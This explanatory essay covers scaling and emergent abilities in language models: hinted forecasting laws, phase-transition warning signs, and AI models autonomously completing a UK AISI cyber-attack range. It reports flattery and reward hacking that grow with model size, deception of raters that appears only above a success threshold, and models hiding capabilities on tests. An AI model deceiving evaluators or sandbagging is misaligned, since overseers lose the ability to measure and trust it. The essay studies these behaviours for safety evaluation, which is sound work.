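Developers should look for failures that depend on model size when they build a larger model, and for failures that depend on the training method whenever they change the method. Steinhardt's post contains evidence of both kinds. Flattery, meaning repeating a user's views back to them, increased with size even in models not trained on human feedback. The agents in Pan's study hacked their rewards more when they were larger, but also when they trained for longer or had finer control over their actions.

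Models of similar size can also behave very differently. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* that reasoning and instruction-following vary a lot among models trained with similar amounts of computation. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model broadly harmful without adding any parameters.

More capable models don't necessarily behave worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra is better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised task. OpenAI credits improvements that range from the mix of training text to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. Better training could have outweighed a harmful tendency that grows with size, so this result doesn't show that scale is harmless.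 Separating the effects of size and training would require training models of several sizes with one method and models of one size with several methods.

### Predicting when an ability will appear

Forecasting has improved a good deal since Wei and colleagues wrote about emergent abilities in 2022. The basic problem is that small models score close to zero on hard tests, which leaves no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by giving the models help, such as part of a worked solution. They found that accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, H, and that more help has a similar effect to more training computation. Apart from a floor and a ceiling, their formula is

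accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = aC + bH + c,

where C is the base-10 logarithm of the computation and a, b and c are constants fitted to the small models.

Suppose a is 2 and b is 8, and that H is 1 when the model sees the whole solution.

| Model | No help | Half the solution | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.1% | 5% | 73% |
| Ten times the computation | 0.7% | 27% | 95% |

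Without help, both models would probably get at most one question right on a test of 100, but the differences are easy to measure when the models are given half the solution. Half the solution adds 4 to z and ten times the computation adds 2, so half the solution raises z as much as a hundredfold increase in computation. The larger model scores 27 per cent with this help, so the forecast for an unaided model with a thousand times the small model's computation is also 27 per cent.

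The method worked well on Delphi, a family of language models trained with the same recipe. Using models trained with up to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, it predicted the school mathematics score of a model trained with 10²³ to within 3 points of the actual 25.9 per cent. The help in this test came from a stronger model that had the solution and influenced the choice of each token. A standard fit to the unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. Every Delphi model below 10²² operations scored 2 per cent or less without help, so the ability looks emergent by the 2022 definition, yet the method predicted it from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation.

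Across five families and three tests, the hints reduced the median error from 21 to 4.3 points. Ordinary extrapolation was sometimes far off. For example, extrapolating from the two smallest Qwen2.5 models gave a forecast of nearly 100 per cent on competition mathematics for a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 12 per cent. The forecast that used the hints was off by 3 points.

The hinted forecasts have weaknesses too. On Delphi, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points when the researchers used only the single original training run at each compute level. The main results also exclude families in which every model scored zero without help, so they don't measure how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. Van Adrichem and colleagues have not yet tried the method on safety tests.

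Zhang and colleagues forecast from the scores of about 7,000 models. For each amount of computation, they estimated the score that 98 per cent of models stay below. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of 98 per cent, but an error of that size could mean that twice as many models as expected exceed the boundary. In mathematics, the boundary kept rising. The checks covered only amounts of computation that earlier models had used, and the researchers warn that a new training recipe could raise scores without extra computation.

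Patel and colleagues measure how well a model predicts each token of an expert's solution. Combinations of these measurements ranked 18 models on unfamiliar reasoning tests with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the loss on ordinary web text. They also helped predict a model's later scores from early in its training, roughly halving the error over an 18-fold range of computation. But the researchers cite earlier work which found that only a minority of scaling laws for particular tasks extrapolate reliably.

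All three approaches need a known task, and two of them need worked solutions. To forecast a new kind of deception, someone would first have to think of it and write an example. These methods also forecast what a model can do, which may differ from what it tends to do. A low deception score might mean a model can't deceive people or that it has no reason to.

### Warning signs before a transition

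Physics offers a more general forecast, which doesn't require a list of tasks. Near a continuous transition, a system recovers more slowly from disturbances and its fluctuations grow. One example is a mean-field magnet whose magnetisation m changes at each step to tanh(m·Tc/T). Above Tc, each step multiplies a small disturbance by about Tc/T, so the disturbance dies away quickly in a hot magnet and slowly near Tc. If random disturbances keep arriving, they accumulate before the magnet recovers, and the variance of m becomes 1/(1 − (Tc/T)²) times the variance of one disturbance.

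| Temperature | Steps to lose half of a disturbance | Variance, relative to one kick |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Tc | 1 | 1.3 |
| 1.1 Tc | 7 | 5.8 |
| 1.01 Tc | 70 | 51 |

During training, developers could nudge the weights and time how long a measured skill takes to return to its previous level, and track how much the skill fluctuates between checkpoints. Slower recovery and larger fluctuations together would suggest that the network is about to change.

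A first-order transition may give no such warning. In the magnet at half of Tc, sweeping the field through zero makes the positive state the favoured one, but any small disturbance to the negative state still shrinks by about five-sixths in a single step. If noise is strong enough to carry the magnet across to the positive state, it flips without its recovery slowing first. The magnet gives a warning only if it stays in the negative state as the field rises further. That state becomes unstable at a field of about 0.53, and recovery slows as the field approaches this value. Lavie and colleagues called the onset of copying in softmax attention unpredictable from observation because of this problem.

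Changes to training settings can also cause false alarms. Halving the number of examples per step roughly doubles the variance of the updates, and changing the step size also alters the fluctuations. Researchers also have to measure the right quantity, because a rare skill has almost no effect on the average loss. Howe's forecasts for small transformers worked because he knew which attention head to watch, so they relied on a known mechanism rather than a general sign of instability.

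These signals are even harder to use across models of different sizes. A larger model usually starts from new random weights, so there is no single system to disturb as its size changes. Developers could train several models at each size and look for unusual results. But if only 2 per cent of runs at a given size develop an ability, ten runs have an 18 per cent chance of including one that does. Fifty runs would raise that chance to 64 per cent, but nobody trains that many copies of a frontier model.

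### A hacking test in December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for testing whether AI models can carry out attacks. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

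This change matters whether or not physicists would call it a phase transition. An attacker gains little from completing most of an attack, so going from no successes to consistent success creates a new risk. The attacks were also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their risks.

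But a pass-or-fail result, like exact-match scoring, can exaggerate how abruptly a model's skills improved. Suppose an attack has 20 stages and the model can try each stage up to ten times.

| Chance that one try works | Chance of passing a stage | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 89% | 10% |
| 30% | 97% | 56% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 98% |

A fivefold improvement in single tries takes the model from almost certain failure to almost certain success. Tests with more varied difficulty suggest that something like this happened. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. The gains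 are large, but GPT-5.6 Sol could already solve some challenges at the other three levels.

Time limits have a similar effect. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a 24-hour limit would have turned more than half of its successes into failures. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI acknowledged GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports intermediate success rates on an earlier AISI range, where a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the older version in 3. Chance alone could explain a difference that small.

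The Zero Energy result therefore doesn't show a phase transition. It compares three models on one network, and the models differ in training and may also differ in size. A finite-size test might compare similar models on simulated networks with different numbers of machines, to see whether the success rate rises more sharply on larger networks.

A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the error can't explain why it failed where the others succeeded. But the error worked rather like a hint in the forecasting studies, so the results don't show how the models would do from outside the network. AISI plans to test attacks from outside and from an existing foothold separately. Zorz lists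 other simplifications, including that no security team responded to the attack.

### Precaution or better measurement?

Some people conclude from the analogy that developers should take precautions before each increase in scale. If a dangerous ability can appear between two model sizes, testing the smaller model isn't enough, and the developer should have safeguards ready before training the larger one. Smaller increases would also leave less room for unseen changes. A thousandfold increase in computation takes about ten doublings, so a developer who tested after each doubling would have nine chances to stop before the final model.

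The objection is that the analogy gives no reason to stop at any particular size. It applies equally to every increase, so a developer can't use it to decide which increases need the most caution or when the precautions are sufficient. A rule based on size would also miss dangers from a new training method or from giving an existing model more tools. The record of actual failures gives better grounds for caution. According to Slashdot, when OpenAI disclosed the six further cases of deception, it also said that the industry's progress on alignment and monitoring did not justify scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

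The other conclusion is that researchers should measure abilities more continuously, so that a sudden pass doesn't surprise them. For a cyber range, van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attack and letting the model finish it. A model that can complete the last quarter of an attack, and later the last half, is making progress that a pass-or-fail score would miss. Hints could also reduce the number of attempts needed for testing. In their experiments on mathematics and other exam questions, one hinted attempt per problem ranked weak models about as accurately as five unaided attempts.

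Steinhardt's example of deception suggests another use for this approach. If a model would try to fool its raters only when its chance of success was at least 91 per cent, a model with a 70 per cent chance would never try. A count of actual deceptions would therefore stay at zero until the model reached that threshold, even as it got better at deceiving. Researchers could instead instruct each model to deceive and measure how often it succeeds.

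Measurement covers only failures that somebody has thought to test for, and it is reliable only if models do their best when asked. Hendrycks and colleagues worried that advanced models might learn to hide their capabilities. A model that was good at deceiving could then score low on a test of deception by hiding that ability.
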